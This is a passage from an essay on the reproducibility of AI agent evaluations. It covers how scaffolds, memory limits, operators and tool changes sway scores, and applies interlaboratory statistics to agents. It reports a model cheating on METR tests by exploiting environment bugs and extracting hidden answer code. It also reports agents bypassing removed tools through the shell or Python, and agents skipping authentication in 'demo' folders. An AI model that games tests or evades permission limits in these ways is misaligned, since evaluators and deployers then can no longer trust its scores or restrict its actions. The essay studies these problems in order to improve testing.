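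The published model coefficients appear to describe a ranking from a single scaffold. The formulas for model reliability and inter-scaffold reliability would then differ only by a small task term, which is consistent with their similar ranges of 0.148 to 0.841 and 0.151 to 0.852, respectively. If so, adding scaffolds would raise reliability where adding tasks barely does. On Online-Mind2Web, unlimited tasks with one scaffold would raise the coefficient only from 0.148 to 0.153. With unlimited tasks and the same variances, two scaffolds would give about 0.27 and five about 0.47, while reaching 0.75 would take 17.

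Varying the kind of task also helps. Hardy and colleagues project that a ranking across diverse tasks would have a coefficient of about 0.44 if all the tasks came from one benchmark, and 0.75 if the same number of tasks came from all nine. A model may happen to suit one benchmark, and more tasks from that benchmark only measure this advantage more precisely. The researchers estimate that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a coefficient of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full HAL evaluation.

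Their pooled standard deviations give a rough estimate of what a second scaffold would add. On the log-odds scale, these are 0.78 for models, 0.52 for models' advantages on particular benchmarks, 0.36 for their advantages in particular scaffolds, and 0.55 for their advantages in particular benchmark-scaffold combinations. With unlimited tasks and one scaffold, these values imply a ceiling of about 0.46 for one benchmark and 0.76 for nine. A second scaffold would raise the nine-benchmark ceiling to about 0.84.

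The researchers then compared their estimates of model strength with rankings from four benchmarks outside the analysis. Agreement averaged 0.79 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of the HAL scores. Each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and the researchers could not rule out on any of the four benchmarks that the two methods do equally well.

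The scaffold figures are based on little data, since each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Most benchmarks pair a general-purpose scaffold with one designed for that benchmark, and these may differ more than two scaffolds a firm would realistically choose between. Hardy and colleagues add that closely matched models lower the coefficient however good the benchmark is, so a value of 0.15 describes one benchmark with one set of models at one time. I put more weight on the existence of the ceiling, which follows from the arithmetic, than on its exact height for any benchmark.

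They also found an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. A new scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves without changing its average success rate. A firm that avoids giving its office agent tasks it is known to fail should recheck which tasks those are after changing the scaffold, even if the success rate stays the same.

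### The same model in different scaffolds

In direct comparisons, the same model's scores in two scaffolds differ by far more than the 2.2 to 6.0 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found between runs of a fixed setup.

| Benchmark | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% (SEAL) | 55.4% (Claude Code) |
| SpatialBench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.4% (minimal scaffold) | 61.7% (Latch) |
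| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% (HAL Generalist) | 68% (SWE-Agent) |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5, medium effort | 12% (HAL Generalist) | 46% (SWE-Agent) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (Standard) | 99.9% (Provider Adapter) |

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects the figures for the two versions of SWE-bench. SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and SEAL is its standard scaffold. The 55.4% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, is weaker evidence than the 45.9%, because Quesma (2026) lists it among scores that nobody had independently verified. The gap may therefore include differences in how the two parties ran the test.

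In *SpatialBench*, Workman, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 146 problems in analysing data on where genes are active in tissue, and ran each problem three times. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a minimal scaffold, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in Latch. The researchers work for LatchBio, which makes Latch, and may have tuned it to problems of this kind, so the 13.6-point gap between Latch and Claude Code probably overstates the gain from a scaffold built by an outside team.

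Their data also illustrate how a scaffold's effect can depend on the model. In the minimal scaffold, Opus 4.5 beat the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 10 points. In Claude Code its lead was only 3 points, because Sonnet gained 17 points from the change and Opus gained 10. Each score has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the difference between these gains could be chance. If it is real, a buyer who saw only the Claude Code scores might reasonably choose Sonnet, the cheaper model.

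The organisers of ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, one for each of two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The adapter run cost about $19,000 and the Standard run about $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

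Both scores can be correct. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, and the adapter score is better for a customer who will use the model with those features on. Many outlets, including TNW, mistakenly mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% adapter score with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% Standard score. Two months before, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that retained reasoning and compaction also tripled Sol's score, so part of the apparent improvement from Sol to Astra came from the change of scaffold.

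Some changes of scaffold matter less. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models with METR's default scaffolds. It used the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. Neither specialised scaffold outperformed the defaults for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5, although one of the defaults, ReAct, is little more than a loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again.

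Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. They point out that six leading models differ by only 4.9 points on SWE-bench Pro in the SEAL scaffold, while Opus 4.5's score changes by 9.5 points between two scaffolds. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because leading models have similar scores almost by definition, and two scaffolds for one model can't show how much scaffolds vary in general.

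Broader data don't settle whether scaffolds or models affect results more. In the pooled analysis by Hardy and colleagues, the standard deviation was 0.79 between scaffolds and 0.78 between models, with wide margins of error on both. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) cites Exgentic, which tested five models in five general-purpose agent designs on six benchmarks and found that the model explained more of the variation than the agent design. The answer probably depends on which models and scaffolds are compared. Scaffold differences are often as large as the model differences people care about, which is reason enough to vary scaffolds.

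A scaffold can also greatly change scores on a benchmark that ranks models well. HAL's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that an updated scaffold based on Claude Code far outperformed the one HAL had used for Opus 4.5, especially after the team fixed some grading errors. Yet CORE-Bench Hard had the highest inter-scaffold reliability of the nine HAL benchmarks. Both results can hold because a scaffold that raises every model's score can leave the ranking unchanged. But decisions that treat a score as a fixed level of ability, such as whether an agent is too capable to release without safeguards, depend on the score itself as well as the ranking.

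### Memory and time limits

The machine an agent works on can affect its score even when the model, scaffold and tasks stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents solve tasks by typing commands, didn't match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the machines.

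Each trial ran in a container, a closed-off part of a computer with its own share of memory and processor time. A container has a guaranteed allocation and a hard limit, and the system kills any container that exceeds the limit. Anthropic had set both to the amount the benchmark recommended for each task, so even a brief spike in memory use ended the trial. The official leaderboard used a service that let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

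Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model and scaffold. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate rose by 6 points overall but hardly changed over the first part of that range. Most of the trials that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway.

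Above three times the recommended resources, extra memory raised success by almost 4 points but reduced errors by only 1.6, so at least 2 points must come from tasks that the agent couldn't previously solve. One task requires fitting a statistical model. Some models start by installing a large set of standard data-analysis packages, which works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its own code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed under either condition. Because of this interaction between model and environment, a tester with small machines would unknowingly favour the second group.

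The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten trials each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, which is expected because these tasks need less memory. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction for several of its own models but didn't rigorously test other companies' models. It also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when demand is high, but it didn't measure this. Anthropic advises doubting any lead of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

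Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample resources, chose settings that don't affect the results, and set an eight-hour limit for every task. Leading models now rarely run out of time. This makes scores from different testers easier to compare, but it also makes the benchmark less like deployments with tight limits. If a firm gives its office agent two minutes per request, a score obtained under an eight-hour limit may be too high for its purposes. Under the maintainers' new rules for version numbers, a change to the agent's tools, data, prompts or resources requires new trials, while a change to the grading only requires rescoring the old ones.

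### Live websites and real tools

Most benchmarks freeze their environment so that every agent faces the same conditions, but Online-Mind2Web runs its 300 tasks on 136 popular live websites. One task is to find used Audi cars made before 2015 on a car-price site and sort them by lowest price. Agents face the same conditions as real users, but a site's layout may change between tests.

Website changes could also explain the benchmark's low inter-scaffold reliability. The two scaffolds in the HAL data, Browser-Use and SeeAct, may suit different models. But if the testers ran them in different weeks, a redesigned website would look like an effect of the scaffold. A tester can separate the two effects by running both scaffolds on the same day and repeating the pair on another day. Testing on a frozen copy of the sites avoids this problem but provides no evidence about how the agent copes with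 changes.

Benchmark designers also choose the tools, usually ones that work. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly selected 400 servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, from the protocol's official registry and tried to start each one once, without repairing anything or supplying credentials. Of these, 48.8% started, 37.5% failed to make a connection, and 13.3% needed credentials. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, 16 of 24 started. That set is so small that the difference between the two groups could be chance, but a failure rate near half in the random draw matters even without the comparison. Testing an agent only with working tools doesn't show what it does when one is missing. It might report the failure, or it might turn to a more powerful tool that still works.

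The 195 servers that started offered 2,766 tools. None had a serious formal error in its definition, so malformed tools seem to be a smaller problem than servers that fail to start. But 58.8% of the tools had no safety annotations, the optional labels that show whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it, compared with 41.5% in the hand-picked set. A permission test whose tools all have clear labels therefore gives the agent information that is often missing in practice, and it may underestimate how often agents choose an overly powerful tool. The number of tools may also matter. The median server offered 8 and the largest 300, while the office agent chooses among three.

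Afsar also counted tools whose names and descriptions closely resemble those of another tool. They made up 2.8% of the real tools, and every similar pair came from the same server. In version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool use, they made up 16.7%, and nearly all the similar pairs were between separate tasks. Tasks built on near-copies of the same tool are partly repeats, so BFCL has fewer independent tasks than its size suggests. Not all artificial tool collections have this problem. In UltraTool, another benchmark, the share was only 0.3%. The method compares wording, so it misses tools that do the same job under different descriptions.

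The random draw covers only servers that run on the user's own machine and come from one package system, about 31% of the registry, and servers that failed once got no second attempt. The registry also includes many servers that may have no users, so a random draw is not the same as a sample of the tools agents use in practice. Weighting the draw by usage would make the test environment more realistic, but Afsar's data don't include usage.

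### The reply from those who keep the setup fixed

A firm that deploys one agent needs to know that agent's score, not how its model would rank in other scaffolds. For that purpose, differences between scaffolds aren't error. The coefficients of 0.94 to 0.99 for complete agents support this argument. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page likewise gives results for each combination of model and scaffold, because the scaffold can make a large difference.

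The reply is right about what the firm needs, but a public leaderboard rarely supplies it. The high coefficients mean that the agents' order would hold on new tasks of the same kind in the same scaffold. They don't cover the firm's own database, machines and time limits. They also apply only to the order, and Hardy and colleagues found the scores themselves considerably less reliable on every benchmark. The firm can use the leaderboard to shortlist agents, but it would still have to test them on its own setup to learn how often they succeed there.

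Defenders of a fixed setup also argue that uncontrolled variety makes it hard to tell what caused a difference in scores. Claude Code and SEAL differ in their tools, instructions and handling of context, so the 9.5-point gap between them can't be attributed to any one of these. For this reason, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* runs every model in Terminus-2, a plain scaffold that works only through a command line. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* makes the related point that without a consistent setup, it is hard to tell a wrong solution from a badly configured environment.

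Rodionov changed one instruction in an otherwise identical agent, encouraging it to stop and report when it met difficulties, after which a script told it to continue. The average score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points in all four combinations of model and effort that he tried, while scores on Terminal-Bench changed slightly in both directions. Because he changed nothing else in the agent, he could attribute the gain to the instruction. But the agent also used more computation, and he couldn't tell whether it had become more effective or had only worked for longer. If he had tested only on ARC-AGI-3, he might have concluded that the instruction helps everywhere.

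A tester can vary the conditions and still keep control by planning the changes. Zhang and colleagues recommend a single specified scaffold for all models, and also a factorial design, which tests every combination of the chosen conditions. The office tester could use two scaffolds and two memory limits, each with and without the database tool. That makes eight combinations, or 400 trials if the 50 tasks are run once in each. Half of the trials have the tool and half don't, so every trial helps to estimate the average effect of removing it. The tester can also see whether the effect depends on the scaffold or the memory limit. If removing the tool costs 1 point in one scaffold and 20 in the other, the average loss of 10.5 points is far from both. The tester should report the two losses separately and read the transcripts to find out what the agent in the second scaffold was using the tool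 for.

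## The case for repetition by independent operators

Testers can deliberately vary only the conditions they think of, such as the scaffold and the memory limit, so they may miss others, such as the name of the folder the agent works in. One remedy is to have other people repeat the test with their own machines and habits. If their result differs by more than chance can explain, some choice mattered, perhaps one the original tester didn't know they had made.

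### Choices an operator may not notice

Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) gives examples from the company's own tests of coding agents. One test measured which cloud provider an agent picks when the request leaves the choice open. The agent picked Azure, Microsoft's own service. But the test ran under a user account named azureuser, so the word "azure" appeared in every file path the agent saw, and the testers couldn't tell whether the agent already preferred Azure or the file paths had influenced its choice.

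In other tests, agents skipped authentication and simplified error handling when a folder had a name like "poc" (proof of concept) or "demo", apparently because the name suggested throwaway code. In a permission test, an operator who keeps the office database in a folder called "demo" might therefore see the agent use its most powerful tool more freely than it would on live records.

The operating system can affect results too. Microsoft gave four models the same requests on Windows and Linux, and several wrote their programs in a different language on each system. Many developers' machines also run a language server, a program that flags errors while the agent is still writing, and a bare test container often lacks one. Agents and code editors update themselves, so their standing instructions may change within days without anyone noticing. Microsoft gives no scores for these comparisons,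 so they show that such choices can matter but not how much.

Operators also differ in choices they make deliberately, such as how much effort to put into elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model performs as well as it can. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, advises operators to tune on one set of tasks and report results on another. Tuning on the reported tasks may produce a score that nobody can repeat on new ones. Operators who don't tune at all may underestimate the model.

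Operators also choose the provider that runs the model. According to NAAIMES, two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one accepts less context or stores the model's numbers with fewer digits. The total score may not reveal the problem. The guidance suggests comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference. It covers tests of models and leaves agents to other documents, but operators testing agents also have to choose a provider.

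Retries and exclusions can change the result after the trials are over. Suppose the office agent completes 40 of its 50 tasks and fails 6, and the database server crashes during the other 4. Three operators could reasonably score this test differently. One counts the crashes as failures and reports a success rate of 80%. Another leaves them out and reports 87% (40 of 46). A third reruns the four crashed trials, gets three successes, and reports 86%.

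### One set of trials, three time horizons

The choice of scoring rule had a much larger effect when METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task doesn't allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold, and calculated the horizon in three ways.

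| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding the trial | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The last estimate is more than 20 times the first, even though all three come from the same operator's tests of the same model. The middle one is so uncertain because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Another rule could change that order, although a fair comparison would require rescoring the other models too.

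METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It also believes the scaffold's prompts and the tasks' wording affect how often a model cheats, so a second operator might see a different amount of cheating even before applying any rule. Operators of permission tests face a similar decision. If the office agent gets round the postcode check and updates the right address, one operator may record a success and another a violation. They need to agree on how to score such cases before comparing their results.

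### How laboratories measure their disagreement

Chemists and engineers have long dealt with laboratories that get different results from the same material. They measure the disagreement in an interlaboratory study, which estimates the variance within laboratories (s_r²) and the variance between them (s_L²). The sum of the two is the reproducibility variance, s_R² = s_r² + s_L².

The basic design in ISO 5725-2 is simple. Every laboratory tests the same samples, the same number of times, with a standardised method that several laboratories already use regularly. The analysis assumes that the results follow an approximately normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. ASTM's *Conducting an Interlaboratory Study to Determine the Precision of a Test Method* (2023), a standard from the American body ASTM that is better known as E691, uses the same layout and recommends these numbers:

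| | Recommended number |
|---|---|
| Laboratories | 30 or more if practical; start with at least 8 so that no fewer than 6 provide acceptable results |
| Materials | at least 3; 6 or more for a broadly applicable result |
| Results per laboratory on each material | usually 3 or 4; as few as 2 or as many as 10, depending on how much they vary |

The calculation begins with s_r², the average of the variances within each laboratory. Next comes s_x̄², the variance of the laboratories' averages. Some of that variance is only noise left over from within the laboratories, so with n results per laboratory the analyst subtracts it:

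s_L² = s_x̄² − s_r²/n

In ASTM's example, eight laboratories measured glucose in five samples of blood serum, three times each. For the second sample, s_r² is 2.235 and s_x̄² is 1.005. The variance between laboratories is therefore 1.005 − 2.235/3, or 0.26, and s_R is √(2.235 + 0.26), or 1.58. That is only slightly more than the standard deviation within a single laboratory, 1.49, so it matters little which laboratory does the test.

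For the first sample, the subtraction gives a slightly negative number, which ASTM's rules replace with zero. The eight laboratories may still have differed, because noise can hide small differences between them. For the third sample, one laboratory reported 138.50, 148.30 and 135.69, a spread about 2.4 times the typical one. E691 includes checks for such cases so that the organisers can investigate before publishing a final figure. Similar checks might flag an agent operator with a faulty container.

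In a study of agents, operators would replace laboratories and a fixed set of tasks would replace each material. One test result could be a run's success rate, since ASTM allows pass-or-fail outcomes if the analyst scores them as ones and zeros and averages them. For a reduced-permission test, each operator could run the tasks with and without the database tool and report the difference. But harm rates often won't fit the assumption of a normal distribution. If an agent does harm in 2% of trials, a run of 50 tasks will usually contain zero, one or two harmful trials, so the counts won't follow a bell curve.

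ASTM also recommends a ruggedness test before the study. In this test, one laboratory deliberately varies the conditions to find out which ones the instructions must control. The factorial design for the office agent could serve this purpose. The participants then need practice. E691 warns that many interlaboratory studies turned out "essentially worthless" because operators didn't know the method well enough. But the organisers shouldn't invite only the best laboratories, because the published precision is supposed to describe ordinary use.

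A gauge study is a similar but smaller design, in which several operators measure the same parts with the same instrument at one site. For example, three operators might each measure ten parts twice. The difference between one operator's two measurements of a part shows repeatability, and the differences between the operators' averages show how much the results depend on the operator. If the operators disagree only about certain parts, there is an interaction between operator and part.

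A firm could do this cheaply with an agent by asking three employees to set up the office test separately from the same written instructions. That would expose differences in prompts, retries and scoring, but not differences that come from the provider or the machines, which the employees share. ASTM Standardization News (2010) describes a layout that combines the two kinds of study, with two operators in each laboratory who each test on two days. It generally recommends the simpler E691 design because laboratories join more willingly and deviate less from the instructions.

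### What two or three operators can show

Repeating an evaluation with only a handful of operators provides very little information about how much results vary between operators in general. This supports ASTM's minimum of six, though that number may seem high for agents, where even one outside repetition is welcome.

Suppose p operators each report one result, and the results of all the operators one cares about would follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If s is the standard deviation of the p results, then (p − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with p − 1 degrees of freedom. That is the distribution of a sum of p − 1 squared, independent values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let q be the value it falls below only 2.5% of the time. In the other 97.5% of cases (p − 1)s²/σ² is larger than q, which rearranges to

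σ < s√((p − 1)/q)

With three operators, one can work out q by hand. A chi-square variable with two degrees of freedom falls below x with probability 1 − e^(−x/2). Setting this probability to 0.025 gives q = −2 ln 0.975, or 0.0506, so the upper limit of the 95% interval is s√(2/0.0506), or 6.3s. Setting it to 0.975 gives the lower limit in the same way.

| Operators | Lower limit on σ | Upper limit on σ |
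|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45s | 31.9s |
| 3 | 0.52s | 6.3s |
| 6 | 0.62s | 2.5s |
| 10 | 0.69s | 1.8s |
| 30 | 0.80s | 1.3s |

ASTM Standardization News gives matching ranges for 6 and 30 laboratories.

If three operators measure success rates of 70%, 72% and 74% for the office agent, s is only 2 points, but σ could be anywhere from 1 to nearly 13 points. Running the test more often at the same three sites wouldn't narrow that range much, because there would still be only three operators. Disagreement is more informative. If they had measured 62%, 72% and 82%, σ would be at least 5 points, and anyone using the score would know that it depends heavily on who runs the test.

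These limits depend strongly on the assumption of normality, and adding operators doesn't remove that dependence. Suppose nine in ten operators get nearly the same result, and the tenth misconfigures the test and gets a very different one. Three randomly chosen operators will all come from the larger group 73% of the time (0.9³), and their close agreement will hide the problem. The calculation also assumes that the operators are a random sample of everyone who might run the test, but three well-funded research institutes probably don't resemble three ordinary firms.

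Two operators are far too few to estimate σ, but comparing their setups can still be very useful for finding out why results differ. OpenAI and ARC Prize reported different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, and comparing their setups drew attention to retained reasoning. Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that comparison drew attention to memory limits. Anyone repeating either test should now control the corresponding factor.

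### The joint exercise of 2025

The nearest thing to an interlaboratory study of agents is a joint testing exercise by the same network of government institutes that published the guidance on elicitation. The network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of nine countries and the European Union. After joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, it turned to agents in a third and published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and treated the scores as secondary.

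One half of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. It used 156 tasks in each of nine languages, two models as agents and two others as judges. Singapore's institute ran all the main tests, once for each combination of model and language. The other institutes translated the tasks and labelled the transcripts. Their work therefore gives some evidence about differences in translation and scoring, but none about whether another operator would have seen the same behaviour on the same English tasks.

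The differences in scoring were large. The stronger judge model disagreed with the human labels on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one on 23 to 41%. When agents began carrying out a harmful request and then paused to ask a question, the human annotators failed them for having started, while some judge models passed them because they hadn't finished. The annotators also differed from one another, with some always choosing pass or fail and others more readily marking a task as impossible to assess.

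The report gives two English pass rates for the same agent, 57.1% in Canada's appendix and 60% in France's. It doesn't explain the difference, but excluding some tasks from one of the calculations would be enough to produce it. If the agent passed 89 of the 156 tasks, its rate is 57.1%, and leaving out eight of the others as impossible to assess would raise it to 60.1%.

The other half of the exercise concerned cybersecurity and looked more like an interlaboratory study. The UK's AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two openly released models on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). They first ran an agreed baseline with ten trials per task so that their setups would match. Each site then varied different settings, such as the temperature, the prompt or the tools.

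Three sites sharing one baseline could have provided a rough first estimate of the variation between operators, but the main analysis pools the results without reporting how much the baseline results differed between sites. Seah and colleagues' statistical model covers temperature, tokens, prompts and tools but has no term for the site. The wide confidence intervals also make it hard to be sure of the conclusions about settings. The analysis found that higher temperatures hurt Model E and not Model F, but the summary swaps the two models in its main finding on temperature.

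The tool tests are directly relevant to operators who run agents with reduced permissions. The researchers removed either the tool for running Python programs or the tools for typing commands, but left the underlying software on the machine. Success fell slightly, and the statistical analysis found no significant effect. The agents had worked around the restriction by starting Python from the command line or running system commands from inside a Python program. On Intercode, removing the Python tool raised token use about 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. The agents had kept most of the tool's power but used it less efficiently, so an operator who looked only at the success rate might wrongly conclude that they hardly needed the tool.

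The network's work on agents is at an early stage. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members met in Seoul as they completed their first guidance document, which covers tests of models, and that further guidance will focus particularly on agents.

### How independent the operators are

Independent operators may still make the same mistakes. In Intercode's Task 79, the agent's instructions were to use a file called encrypt.txt, but the file on the machine was encrypt.py, which caused 4 of 10 attempts by one agent to fail. In Task 7, every attempt by both agents failed, and a transcript showed one of them unable to download a file that was available in a web browser. Other institutes using the same task files and network restrictions would reproduce these failures without learning anything about the agents' ability.

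A shared grader has the same weakness. The Princeton University researchers who found grading errors in τ-bench also measured how well agents predicted their own failures. They report that almost every agent scored better on this measure when tested on a subset of tasks without known errors. A second operator using the original answer key would have confirmed the lower scores.

It is possible to put a number on what sharing costs. Let σ_c² be the variance of the error that all the operators have in common, and σ_o² the variance of the error that each adds independently. The average of p operators then has an error variance of

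σ_c² + σ_o²/p

Adding operators reduces only their separate errors, not the error they share. Comparing their results doesn't reveal the shared error, because it shifts every result equally. If the shared error has a standard deviation of 3 points and the separate errors 2 points, ten operators will see a spread of about 2 points and calculate a standard error of 0.6 for their average, when the true figure is 3.1. Their average is about as precise as one from 1.4 fully independent operators.

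Shared software is still useful. NAAIMES recommends common frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot because they prevent many of the errors operators make when writing their own code, and make it easier for others to repeat a test. If every operator wrote everything from scratch, a difference between two results could have almost any cause. A second operator can get the benefits of both shared software and independence by starting with the original code and provider, to check that the instructions are complete, and then replacing the grader, the provider and the scaffold one at a time. If the result changes when the grader does, the operators know to examine the grader.

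An operator's independence also depends on its legal and financial ties to the developer. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its own tasks, which made it more independent in technical terms than a tester who uses the developer's benchmark. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it understood the review to concern confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's judgment that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals also relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI.

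That kind of access is hard to get on other terms. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and answered questions about its own safety practices, which it doesn't do for an outsider with an ordinary account. Openly released models, like those in the cybersecurity exercise, avoid the problem because every operator can run a copy. But operators who host a model themselves are at particular risk of setting it up badly and testing a weaker version. Keeping test questions private stops developers from training on the answers, but outsiders then can't repeat the test unless the owner shares the questions.

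Cost rules out many large studies. The full HAL evaluation costs more than $47,000, so eight operators repeating it would spend over $376,000. ASTM advises laboratories to put effort into including more materials and more laboratories instead of collecting many repeated results at a few, and this advice probably applies to agent evaluations too. Eight operators who each ran the 50 office tasks three times would produce 1,200 trials for each version of the agent. Those trials would not give a very precise estimate of the success rate on all possible office tasks, but they would show far more about whether the result depends on the operator than the same number of trials run by one operator.

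## The case for testing and approving tool changes locally

Suppose eight operators removed the database tool from the office agent, and all found that harm fell while task success held up. A ninth firm considering the same change still doesn't know what its own agent uses the tool for, or how many of its requests lack a postcode. Supporters of local approval would treat those results as a good reason to try the change. The person responsible for the deployment would then test it there and accept or refuse it for that deployment alone.

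Even a result that holds everywhere may not settle whether a particular firm should keep a tool. Suppose removing the tool always lowers task success by 2 percentage points and harm by 0.8 points. A firm with 400 requests a month would have, on average, 8 more failed requests and 3.2 fewer harmful ones. If a clerk needs 15 minutes to finish each failed request, removing the tool adds 2 hours of work a month. A firm that can repair a damaged record from a backup in 20 minutes saves only about 1 hour of repairs, so it should probably keep the tool. A firm without backups, where each repair takes 10 hours, saves 32 hours and should remove it.

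### Two kinds of change and two kinds of approval

The firm decides whether and when to remove the database tool. It has outside evidence to start from, and if it does nothing, the agent keeps working as before. When a supplier changes a tool, the supplier chooses the date and may not announce it. There is usually no outside evidence yet, because the version is new to everyone. Refusing the change may mean going without a security fix, and if the tool runs on the supplier's machines, the firm may be unable to keep the old version.

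The firm also tests for different things in the two cases. Before cutting an agent's permissions, it must check whether the agent can still do its job and whether the cut reduces harm. Before accepting an altered tool, it must check whether anything the firm relied on has changed and whether the tool can now do more than the firm agreed to.

Approving a tool change also differs from approving an action. When the firm's administrator approves a new version of the record editor, the decision covers every call the agent makes to it until the next change. The administrator can spend a day on tests but can't know which addresses the agent will enter later. A manager who clicks "allow" on an edit to Anna Lind's address approves only that edit. The manager can see the address, but has a few seconds to decide and no way to check that the editor works as described. An "always allow" button blurs this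 difference because it lets a manager give standing permission in the middle of a task, without any testing.

### Where changes and questions appear in MCP

Most of the evidence on tool changes comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In MCP, a server provides the tools, and the host is the application that contains the scaffold, runs the model and forwards its calls. The server gives the host a list of tools, each with a name, a description, a schema of the inputs it accepts, and sometimes safety annotations, such as a read-only label. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tool without annotations counts as destructive, and that hosts must not trust annotations from untrusted servers.

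A tool's description goes into the model's context, so a supplier can change an agent's behaviour by rewording the description, perhaps even with text irrelevant to the task. A server can notify the host when its list of tools changes, and the host can then fetch the new list. But if the supplier rewrites a tool's code without changing its entry in the list, there is no list change to report.

Either the host or the server can consult the user before a call runs. The host can show a prompt before it forwards the call, and the server can send a question for the host to pass on to the user. The second method, called elicitation in the protocol, works only if the host supports it. The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but it doesn't require hosts to enforce this. It also leaves open whether a server should go ahead or stop when the host can't pass on its question.

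### One local approval, step by step

Suppose the office agent uses version 2.3 of the record editor and the supplier releases version 2.4. The administrator's first job is to keep the agent on version 2.3 until someone decides whether to upgrade. This means pinning the editor and every library it depends on, so that each stays at a fixed version. Pinning the editor alone isn't enough, because a tool can change when its libraries do. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, found three tools that gave different responses after a reinstall at the same version number, because the software they were built on accepted a wide range of versions of one library. If the editor runs on the supplier's machines, the firm can't pin it and can only store the tool's definition and some of its responses, then check regularly that the current tool still matches them.

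The administrator then compares the two definitions. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes a security layer for MCP that would automate this step. The supplier signs each definition and gives every change a new version number. When the user approves a definition, the host stores its version number and a hash, a short code computed from the content. The host asks for approval again if the version number rises, or if the content changes without a new version number. A definition can also include a hash of the supplier's interface specification, so that changes to the interface trigger a new approval too, but this wouldn't catch new code behind an unchanged interface.

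In the office, the comparison shows that version 2.4 accepts a list of record numbers, while version 2.3 accepted only one. The tool has the same name, but an agent that could alter one record per call can now alter all 400 in one call.

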